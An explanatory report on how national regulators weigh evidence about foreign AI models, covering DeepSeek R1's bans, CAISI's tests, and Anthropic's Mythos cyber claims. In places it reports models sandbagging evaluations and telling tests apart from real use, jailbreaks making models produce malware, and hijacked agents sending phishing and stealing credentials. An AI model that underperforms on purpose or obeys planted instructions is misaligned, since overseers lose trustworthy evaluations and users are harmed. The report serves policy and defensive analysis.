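# How national regulators respond when a foreign AI lab announces a new capability

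## What a government can know about a model it cannot test

A capability announcement is a developer's public claim that its AI model can do something new and consequential, whether or not the developer releases the model. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides who may use it. Most notable models come from the United States and China. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science prepared for governments by over 100 experts, puts their shares for 2024 at 64.5% and 24.2%. In nearly every other country, a capability announcement is about a foreign model that local officials have usually never used.

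On August 14, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It said it would withhold the weights, the trained parameters that let anyone download and run a model, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A bank supervisor outside China who read this had to decide whether to tell banks anything, based on a company's warning about its own product.

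### The actors

The developer's home government has legal power over it, and sometimes a request is enough. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI at first opened its model GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", because the American government wanted time to assess what it could do. Foreign regulators rarely have that much influence over the developer. They are financial supervisors, central banks, cyber agencies, data protection authorities and AI offices, and they mostly have authority over firms at home, such as banks and utilities. Those firms operate the software in which a new model might find security flaws, so they do most of the work that a regulator asks for.

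Safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain set up the first in 2023. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government argued that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because those tests require very sensitive knowledge. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), is part of a government ministry and reports annual funding of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before release and shares its findings with the British and allied governments. It is not a regulator, and in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. AISI relies on developers to give it access to unreleased models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos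 Preview.

The American institute has had three names. It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Its newest name, CAISSI, ends in "Super Intelligence". Most of its published tests carry the name CAISI. Its official brief, as CAISSI states it, covers voluntary agreements with developers and assessments of American and foreign systems. Under the same brief, it is also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign regulator reading a CAISI test of an American model should keep that second job in mind, because it could affect which measurements the institute publishes, though it is no reason to think them wrong.

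Institutes with this much capacity are rare. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) compared the public arrangements of 24 countries as of August 2026. Most were fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying developers' claims. A gap was particularly evident in the exchange of risk information across borders, which a country without its own testers would have to rely on.

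### Seven kinds of evidence

A regulator can get evidence about a foreign model from seven sources. The table lists them from weakest to strongest. Further down the table, the evidence comes more directly from the model, and the developer has less control over which questions get answered.

| Evidence | What a regulator can learn | What stays out of view | Who chose what to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
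| Press coverage | That a claim exists, and how outside experts took it | Test conditions, and most of the numbers | The developer, then the reporter |
| The developer's own report | Scores, methods, worked examples | Tests that the developer skipped or left out | The developer |
| A developer briefing | Unpublished findings, answers to questions | Whether the answers are right | The developer |
| A briefing from another government | The judgement of officials who may have tested the model | Often the method and the raw results | That government |
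| Another country's published test | Scores with methods and comparisons | Matters specific to the reader's own country | The testing institute |
| One's own test through the developer's servers | Answers to one's own questions | The model's internals, and any version the developer keeps back | The tester picks the questions, the developer sets the access |
| One's own test of downloaded weights | The same, plus behaviour after someone strips out the safeguards | How the developer trained the model and runs its own service | The tester, once the developer has published |

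GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released two months before GLM-5.3, shows how much the source of an assessment can matter. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) said the model rivalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in agentic capabilities, meaning its skill at carrying out long tasks with software tools, at roughly half the running cost. Z.ai made a similar claim, placing the model roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) later put its cyber skill level with Opus 4.6, a model from February. One of CAISI's tests gives a model 41 past flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, against 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 40.7% for GPT-5.5.

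CAISI re-ran two of Z.ai's published benchmarks and reproduced the results, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 on a standard set of graduate-level science questions. But GLM-5.2 fell behind on tests that Z.ai had not picked, including a private CAISI software engineering test whose questions could not have leaked into any model's training data. A reader could therefore have verified the company's figures and still ranked the models wrongly. The more serious problem for a bank supervisor was that Z.ai published no results for cyber capability or the strength of the model's safeguards.

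A developer briefing can fill some of these gaps. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, and that they keep much of this private. Officials can ask about it in a briefing, but it is difficult to know what to ask without testers of their own. If the developer attaches a confidentiality condition, officials may also be unable to pass the useful parts on to the banks that need them.

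A regulator has reason to rank a briefing from another government above the developer's, because the other government has no model to sell and may have run the model itself. Britain and Australia agreed in May 2026 that their institutes would track frontier AI together, including its use in cyberattacks, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026). However, the regulator often cannot see how the other government reached its view. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models, so an ally who hears that a model passed does not learn which tests it passed.

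A published test solves that problem, and it can reveal things that no developer would think to put in a press release. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests when someone typed them in directly, but refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step. A published test still leaves out whatever the testing institute had no reason to examine. CAISI's assessment covers a browser engine, which matters in every country, but not the payment systems of Indian or Australian banks.

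A regulator can test a closed model only through the developer's servers, so much of what it learns depends on the access it is given. CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of the American models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, which the public cannot use. A regulator with an ordinary subscription would be testing the safeguards along with the model, and might conclude that the model lacked a dangerous capability when the safeguards were only blocking it. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes adjusting testing hours for such differences. He multiplies each evaluator's hours by one factor for independence and another for access. The access factor is 0.2 for the ordinary public interface, 0.4 for the same interface with higher usage limits, 0.7 for permission to retrain the model and 1.0 for full access to the weights. A thousand hours of fully independent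 testing through the public interface therefore counts as 200. Mehta calls the access factors placeholders, so the exact ratio means little, but he also observes that national institutes often get less access than a developer's own testers, a difference that total testing hours don't show.

A government that downloads a model's weights can test the model without the developer's involvement. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on its own servers without contacting Z.ai's, so Z.ai could not watch the test, change the model halfway through or end it. This approach requires hardware and skilled staff, and CAISI warns that the model might behave differently on Z.ai's own service, especially on security. The more serious drawback is that a tester can download the weights only when everyone else can, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

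Even this evidence has limits that full access to the model would not remove. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in real use. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed on purpose.

The table's order is a rule of thumb. Press stories sometimes report independent tests, as the June Axios story did with two by security companies. Private information from a government that tested the current model may be more useful than a published test of the previous one. Some evidence is also hard to rank. AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), apparently before its weights were released, and AISI planned a further test after the release.

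### Why a developer may overstate or understate

The weaker kinds of evidence all pass through the developer, so its motives matter. The most obvious reason to overstate a capability is to increase sales, but attracting investment can be a stronger one. By CAISI's figures, Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and had reached about $65 billion by mid-July, some 600 times its 2025 revenue. It was also planning a second listing to raise more capital. Investors pay that multiple because of what they expect the models to do, and a claim about capability can raise that expectation. A developer may also want influence over regulation. If it persuades a government that models like its own are dangerous, officials are likely to consult it when they write the rules, and it may favour rules that are too expensive for smaller rivals to follow.

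Liability and fear of restriction also give developers reasons to play down what their models can do. Bengio and colleagues judge it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because harms are hard to trace to a design choice. A developer that has stated in writing that its model can break into company networks makes a future plaintiff's case easier to prove. And after the American government intervened over two Anthropic models and then over GPT-5.6, any American developer could see that a strong result on hacking might delay its launch.

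Z.ai's behaviour over one summer fits either set of motives. In June it published no cyber results for GLM-5.2, possibly because it had not run the tests. In August it wrote near the top of its page for *GLM-5.3* that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* called that capability a new selling point. The reporters Baptista and Chen noticed that Z.ai's plan to start with a select group of launch partners echoed the language of Project Glasswing, the programme in which Anthropic gives chosen organisations early use of Mythos to find and fix flaws in their software. They also quoted an analyst who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as a reason to delay releasing weights.

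The warning may still be true. A company that says its model is dangerously good at hacking also tells customers that the model is good at code, whether or not the company is sincere. The delay is mild evidence of sincerity, since a developer that waits risks losing customers to one that does not, but the risk from waiting two weeks is small. A regulator cannot correct for this by discounting every claim by a fixed amount, because it does not know which way a given claim errs. When a company's motive is suspect, it makes sense for the regulator to look for a test by someone who does not share that motive.

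### What a regulator can do at home

Mehta points out that finding a risk and acting on it are separate problems. A foreign regulator has to act through the firms it oversees, and its lightest tool is a meeting. It calls in bank executives or their heads of security, tells them what it knows and hears how ready they are. The meeting creates no binding requirements, though few banks decline an invitation from their supervisor. The regulator can also issue an advisory, which gives everyone the message in writing as official advice but creates no new legal duty.

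A supervisory letter has more force. It sets out what the regulator expects of the firms it oversees under existing rules, and inspectors can ask about it on their next visit. The regulator can add a deadline, such as thirty days to report which critical systems still lack security updates, so that it is clear when a firm has failed to comply. The strongest measure is a ban on use, which may cover government devices, one industry or everyone in the country.

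A ban works much better against some risks than others. A ban on use directly addresses the risk that staff will send confidential data to a server abroad. But if the worry is that criminals will use the model to attack banks, a domestic ban doesn't stop them, and it takes a tool away from the people defending the banks. Against that risk, the regulator can only press banks to strengthen their defences, through meetings, letters and deadlines.

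The European Union is a partial exception. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to foreign developers that put a model on the European market. Mehta notes that rules of this type apply mainly when a product goes on sale, and that a system a developer keeps for internal use falls largely outside any formal regime.

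### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the choice that regulators then face the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may adopt a useless or harmful measure and may then be stuck with it, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave the public exposed. Bengio and colleagues attribute the dilemma to gaps in the science and to developers' private knowledge, and they recommend no policy for resolving it. The *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the risk of waiting more starkly, warning that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has gone. The panel's press release, summarised in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), added that the evidence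 governments do get often conflicts and does not necessarily reflect local realities.

The survey by Bengio and colleagues is itself an example of how slowly evidence arrives. It came out in February 2026 and covers work published before December 2025, so it predates Mythos, GPT-5.6 and both of the Z.ai models.

The dilemma is worse for a foreign regulator than for the home government, because the developer knows more than its home government, which knows more than governments elsewhere. Acting early might lead a bank to pull engineers off other repairs to prepare for a model that proves ordinary, while waiting might leave flaws unfixed when somebody uses the model to exploit them.

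The dates for recent Chinese models suggest how long a government would wait for test results. CAISI, one of the best-equipped testers, dated its assessment of GLM-5.2 July 8, 22 days after Z.ai released the model on June 16. Z.ai gave two weeks' notice before the weights of GLM-5.3 were due, and Moonshot AI allowed at most eleven days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights. A government that worked at CAISI's speed and insisted on testing the weights itself would have its answer about three weeks after attackers could get the model. If the developer never publishes the weights, the government can't run that test and has to decide based on what others choose to tell it.

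## DeepSeek R1 in 2025: a foreign model that anyone could download

The Chinese company DeepSeek announced its R1 model and published the weights on January 20, 2025, so any government with the hardware could start testing it immediately. DeepSeek said R1 matched o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The company also offered R1 as a free chatbot, through a website and a phone app that sent whatever users typed to servers in China. Nearly all early official measures were about the chatbot.

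### The $5.6 million claim

R1 became famous for being cheap. DeepSeek put the cost of training at $5.6 million over two months. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) compares this with the hundreds of millions that Western competitors typically invest. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model from which it built R1. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It said in the report that the total covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments. The total also left out salaries, the price of buying the chips, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at $294,000. Comparing the total with a competitor's costs is fair only if those costs exclude the same things.

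On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, nearly $589 billion, and the Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Investors had assumed that leading AI would keep requiring enormous purchases of advanced chips. R1's performance and the app's sudden rise to the top of Apple's US App Store probably did more to start the sell-off than the cost figure, which had been public since late December.

### What the first orders relied on

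Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek the day after the crash. DeepSeek answered on January 29 that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to European data protection law. The Garante found that the website still worked for people who had already registered. On January 30 it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately, without waiting for its investigation to finish.

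The Garante based its order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Its evidence was limited to DeepSeek's letter, its own check of the app stores and website, and the privacy policy. That policy existed only in English, did not give a specific legal basis for each use of data, and disclosed that data was stored in China. DeepSeek had also failed to appoint a representative in the EU. The Garante did not cite R1's capabilities and did not need to, because a much less capable chatbot would have broken the same rules.

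South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission began in a similar way, under the country's privacy act, but spent longer gathering facts. It had to contact DeepSeek by email because the company had no Korean representative. DeepSeek replied on January 31, conceding that it had not taken Korean law into account. On February 15, it withdrew the app from Korean stores at the commission's recommendation. People who already had the app could still use it. According to Fortune (2025), the commission "strongly advised" them to be careful and to keep personal information out of their prompts.

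On April 24 the commission published its findings, which concerned user data and again did not address the model's capabilities. DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and the full text of prompts had gone to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. GRC Report's *PIPC Calls for Changes to DeepSeek’s Privacy Practices* (2025) describes that firm as closely tied to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek had already stopped sending prompts there on April 10, and the commission told it to delete what it had sent. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) explains that the recommendations would count as an official correction order if DeepSeek accepted them within ten days, with a report due in 60 days. Downloads resumed on April 28, although Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea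 After Two Months* describes DeepSeek's acceptance as partial.

The Korean inquiry also shows that a privacy policy can be misleading evidence of what a company collects. DeepSeek's policy said it collected "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which can help identify a person by how they type. Korea's intelligence service and the American state of Oregon both cited this kind of collection in February. DeepSeek later told the commission that it had drafted the clause before deciding what to collect, and that it had never gathered such data. That is the company's own account, but the commission did establish that DeepSeek sent prompts to Volcano Engine, which was a better reason for concern.

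Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's cooperation in Korea partly to the commission's record, which includes ordering a company to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. They also think DeepSeek may have valued the Korean market more than any single European one. In Europe, DeepSeek appointed a representative only on May 28, a week after the Greek authority ordered it to. They allow that a company reported to have fewer than 200 employees may simply have been unable to handle a dozen investigations at once.

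Taiwan and Australia acted on national security grounds, and restricted use by public bodies rather than by the public. Taiwan's measure came on January 31. In *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs based the restriction on 2019 principles for restricting products that endanger national cybersecurity. The principles apply to government agencies, public schools and state-owned enterprises, and to critical infrastructure through the authorities that oversee each industry. The ministry cited DeepSeek's Chinese origin and the risk of data leaking across borders, but no test of the app or the model.

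Australia followed on February 4 with a mandatory direction under its Protective Security Policy Framework, the security rules for federal bodies. Government entities had to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and block access to them. Stephanie Foster, who issued the direction on the advice of security and intelligence agencies, found "an unacceptable level of security risk", according to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*. She cited the amount of data that DeepSeek collected and the possibility that a foreign government could demand it. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists the same kind of restriction on TikTok in 2023 and a ban on the Russian security company Kaspersky's products 17 days after the DeepSeek ban. Officials were using an established procedure for foreign software that handles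 sensitive data, which helps explain how they could act within about two weeks of R1's release.

American agencies acted separately, each for its own staff. The Navy acted first, on January 24, three days before the market crash. It told personnel not to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity", citing concerns about the model's "origin and usage". The Pentagon began blocking the website on January 28, after some employees had used it for about two days. The House of Representatives and NASA imposed restrictions by the end of the month, and Texas banned the app from state devices. Virginia's governor gave more technical evidence than most in an order of February 11. He cited security research that found the app contained code that could send login details to China Mobile, a state-owned company banned from operating in the United States, and that it switched off encryption on some Apple devices.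 A bill to ban DeepSeek from all federal devices, introduced on February 7, had not passed a year later.

These authorities aimed their bans at the risk that confidential information would end up in China, and the bans suited that purpose. They were not aimed at the separate risk that people would misuse R1's capabilities. In January 2025 the security firm Kela used an old trick for getting around safeguards to make R1 produce password-stealing software and ransomware instructions.

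### Eight months later, a test

CAISI published its evaluation on September 30, 2025. It compared R1, its May update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1 with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three models from OpenAI: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost all of the 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also challenged the idea that DeepSeek was cheap. One of the American models cost 35% less on average for similar performance. This was the cost of using the models, which is separate from the $5.6 million for training.

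The security results were worse for DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, by Christakis, reports that hijacked agents running on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of tests, while those running on GPT-5 never did. It also reports that R1-0528 tried to steal users' login details in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for GPT-5 and Opus 4.

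CAISI is open to the obvious criticism that it belongs to a rival government. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, introduced the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was also working under a White House plan that required it to look for foreign influence in Chinese models. It reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. A regulator in a third country might also want to know about American narratives, but CAISI had no instruction to look for those.

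The security findings are more reliable than the framing, because CAISI ran the weights on its own machines and anyone else could do the same. Several companies had tested R1 before CAISI did. WithSecure, a Finnish security firm, got hostile instructions past R1 in 77% of attempts and past OpenAI's o1-preview in 27%. Palo Alto Networks' research team broke R1's safeguards with three techniques. These firms sell security products, so they have some reason to find problems, but they don't share CAISI's reason to favour American models. Outsiders cannot check all of CAISI's results, because some of its benchmarks are private.

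CAISI has kept testing Chinese models. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts the model about eight months behind the frontier. According to Digital Today, this made it roughly level with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Regulators can also use the lag as a rough forecast. If it holds, a downloadable model will match today's best closed model in under a year.

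The Kimi K3 test of July 2026 partly answers the neutrality criticism, because AISI and CAISI carried it out jointly. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, while top American models averaged 76.2%. But CAISI acknowledges that it estimated Kimi K3's cyber capability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, whereas the estimates for other models draw on more benchmarks. Shen also notes that the American models were not named.

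A private ranking put Chinese models much closer to American ones. 박 (2026) reports in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world in October, three points behind the best American model, and placed DeepSeek second on cybersecurity. The ranking covers newer models and uses different tests, so it does not show that CAISI was wrong in July. But a regulator who relied on the July results in October could have underestimated the models available by then.

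### What a ban on the app cannot reach

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, change and redistribute it. Christakis points out that an organisation running the model on its own servers sends nothing to China, which removes the main objection behind the Taiwanese and Australian measures. India's finance ministry told its staff on January 29 to avoid AI tools, including ChatGPT, on office devices, but the technology minister later said that DeepSeek's model could run on Indian servers after security checks.

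Running the model locally does not remove the weaknesses that CAISI measured or the censorship, because both are in the weights. The security firm Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's official R1 files, but it did find modified versions that could run arbitrary code on a computer as soon as someone loaded them.

An employer can ban downloaded weights on its own machines if it words the rule broadly enough. In August 2025, following requirements from the US Department of Energy, the University of Idaho prohibited DeepSeek on all department-owned devices, specifically including downloadable open-weight models. In Australia, Victoria's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* covers everything DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which the Victorian Government could read as including weights.

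Enforcement against the general public is much harder. The Brussels think tank CEPS notes in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that Italy banned the app within 72 hours, while the weights remained freely available on Hugging Face. To ban the model itself, a government would have to track down copies of the weights on mirror sites and file-sharing networks in many countries. CEPS proposes placing legal duties on the platforms that host the files, which might slow new downloads but would not remove the copies people already have.

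Even the app was hard to remove. In June 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content, saying it unlawfully transferred users' data to China, and asked them to decide whether to block it in Germany. Both left it in their stores. Christakis thinks the legal argument was weak because, under European guidance, a company that collects data directly from users is not "transferring" it in the GDPR's sense. Other GDPR duties still apply.

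Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek's downloads rose 960% in the nine months after R1's release, while its market share in the West stayed low. NIST gives a similar figure, nearly 1,000%, and specifies that it counted downloads from model-sharing platforms, which the app bans did not cover. Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model, but they show that the bans had not stopped the weights from spreading.

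### From data leaks to dependence

By late 2026 American officials' concerns extended beyond data leaks. On September 8 the NSA (2026), the FBI and the cyber agency CISA issued an advisory accusing China-based companies of distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, so the new model gains some of the original's abilities at a fraction of the cost. An American developer can try to detect and block accounts that harvest outputs, but blocking them doesn't affect models already trained on those outputs and published.

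On November 20 the Republican chairmen of two House committees released a report on Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use these models widely and that much of the use is hard to track. The committee compared the models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was affordable and worked. Removing that equipment then took years and billions of dollars. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairmen want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

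This seems to conflict with Lutnick's description of DeepSeek the year before as "trailing far behind". The chairmen attribute the spread of Chinese models partly to "near-frontier performance" and say the United States has no open-weight competitor at the price and quality customers want. Both descriptions could have been accurate at the time, because the models improved a great deal in those 14 months. The chairmen also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. CAISI's tests have the same limit. Running the weights can expose a flaw, but a good score on 19 benchmarks would not rule out a hidden one.

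## Claude Mythos Preview: what Anthropic announced in April 2026 and what outsiders could check

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it said it had no plans to release the model to the public. So nearly every foreign regulator had to judge Mythos from what Anthropic wrote about it and how other people reacted, whereas any government could download DeepSeek R1 on the day DeepSeek announced it.

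Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that about two weeks before the announcement, Anthropic accidentally exposed a blog post calling the model "a step change" in AI performance. The company had misconfigured its publishing system.

### The claims

Anthropic claimed in its main document, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos had found thousands of high-severity zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), "including some in every major operating system and web browser". Anthropic gave three examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Automated tools had missed a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which much of the world's software uses to handle video, despite running the faulty line of code five million times. In Linux, which runs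 most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to go from ordinary user access to complete control of the machine.

Anthropic researchers published the technical details the same day. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared Mythos with Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model. They focused mainly on exploits, which are working attacks built on a flaw. Given a set of known flaws in Firefox, Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. The team also ran both models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the damage on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once. Mythos reached the top step, full control of the program, on ten fully updated targets. Anthropic engineers with no security training had also asked Mythos for an exploit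 overnight and had one by morning.

Carlini and colleagues added that they had not trained the model for any of this, and that its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided. If that is right, other developers' models will probably acquire the same skill as they get better at programming, even if their developers don't intend it.

Some examples look less alarming in the technical post than in the announcement. The team judged that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. The Firefox exploits used flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, and they worked against a test version without the browser's sandbox, which isolates a web page from the rest of the computer. A bank supervisor who read only the announcement, or only the press, would have missed these details.

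### Project Glasswing

Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread soon and set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. It named eleven partners, all based in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

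Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits were for its own product at its own prices, so they probably cost the company much less than $100 million. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It also disclosed that it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials, and it offered to work with local, state and federal representatives but made no similar offer to foreign governments.

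JPMorgan was the only bank among the first members of Project Glasswing. S&P Global (2026) reported that executives at Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and BNY had confirmed by May 11 that their banks also had access to the model, and that, according to a source, no eurozone bank had access as of May 8. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so and reported that partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In October, Anthropic began moving members into a broader programme with three levels of access, open to qualified security professionals.

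### What an outsider could check that week

The flaws that maintainers had already fixed were the easiest to verify. A competent engineer could compare the old OpenBSD code with the new, find the mistake and confirm how long it had been there. But the code didn't show how Mythos had found it. Anthropic reported that the model had worked without human help after a single prompt, and that a thousand runs on OpenBSD had cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Only someone with access to Mythos could repeat those runs.

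The age of the OpenBSD flaw is also weaker evidence of a new capability than it seems, because AI had already found decades-old flaws before April 2026. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, had been finding flaws in critical open-source software since mid-2025, including some in the encryption library OpenSSL that were more than 25 years old.

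Over 99% of the flaws that Anthropic said it had found were still unfixed, and it withheld their details. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". To partly address this, they published cryptographic hashes of several documents. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, and nobody can later produce a different file with the same hash. When Anthropic publishes a document, anyone can confirm that it had that exact document on April 7. Until then, the hash is no evidence of what the document contains, and the team acknowledged that the files "could be empty". The hashes covered only the flaws and exploits mentioned in the post, not the thousands in the headline.

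The estimate of thousands of serious flaws depended on a small sample. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic calculated that, if the rest were similar, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. But Anthropic said it sent the most severe reports to human reviewers, so the sample was probably not typical. The review supports the claim that many of the findings were real and serious, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of the total.

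Anthropic's broadest claims were the hardest to check. Anthropic said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, but it described no head-to-head test between Mythos and human experts. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is better evidence because the same team gave both models the same tests. That comparison was still internal, though, and outsiders could run only Opus 4.6.

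### Why responsible disclosure hides the evidence

Much of this secrecy was ordinary good practice. Under responsible disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maintainers. The researcher publishes the details only after the maintainers have written a fix and users have installed it. Publishing earlier would show criminals how to attack machines that still have the flaw.

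In Anthropic's disclosure process, Mythos reviews its own reports and discards the trivial ones, human contractors check the most serious of the rest, and Anthropic sends those to the maintainers. Anthropic then publishes the details no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw, so details of a flaw reported on the day of the announcement could be published as late as August 20. The 135-day period had not started for flaws still waiting for human review.

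The more flaws a model finds, the further software maintainers fall behind in fixing them, and the larger the share of the evidence that stays secret. Outsiders might be able to check a claim of ten flaws within weeks, but checking a claim of thousands takes months. This is awkward for a regulator, because if the larger claim is true, banks need to start preparing immediately. If the regulator waits until the details are public, its advice will come after the most careful banks have installed the fixes.

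Disclosure rules do not explain every gap, though. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the public had seen "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They wanted to know how often Mythos had reported a flaw in sound code. Anthropic could have published that rate without exposing any flaw. If the model raised thousands of false alarms, skilled people would have to sort through them, which would make it less useful to both attackers and defenders.

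Carlini and colleagues had answered part of the question. Most of the flaws they described were errors in how a program uses memory, which an automatic tool can confirm by detecting the error as the program runs. They had not yet found a false alarm in FFmpeg using that tool. Other kinds of flaw are harder to confirm, and they gave no overall rate of false alarms. Schneier remained critical when Anthropic later published a status report on the project. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he noted that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and objected that the company was still asking people to trust it.

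### The meeting at the Treasury

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of some of the largest American banks at the Treasury's headquarters to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting, citing people familiar with it. Bessent and Powell had summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan could not attend.

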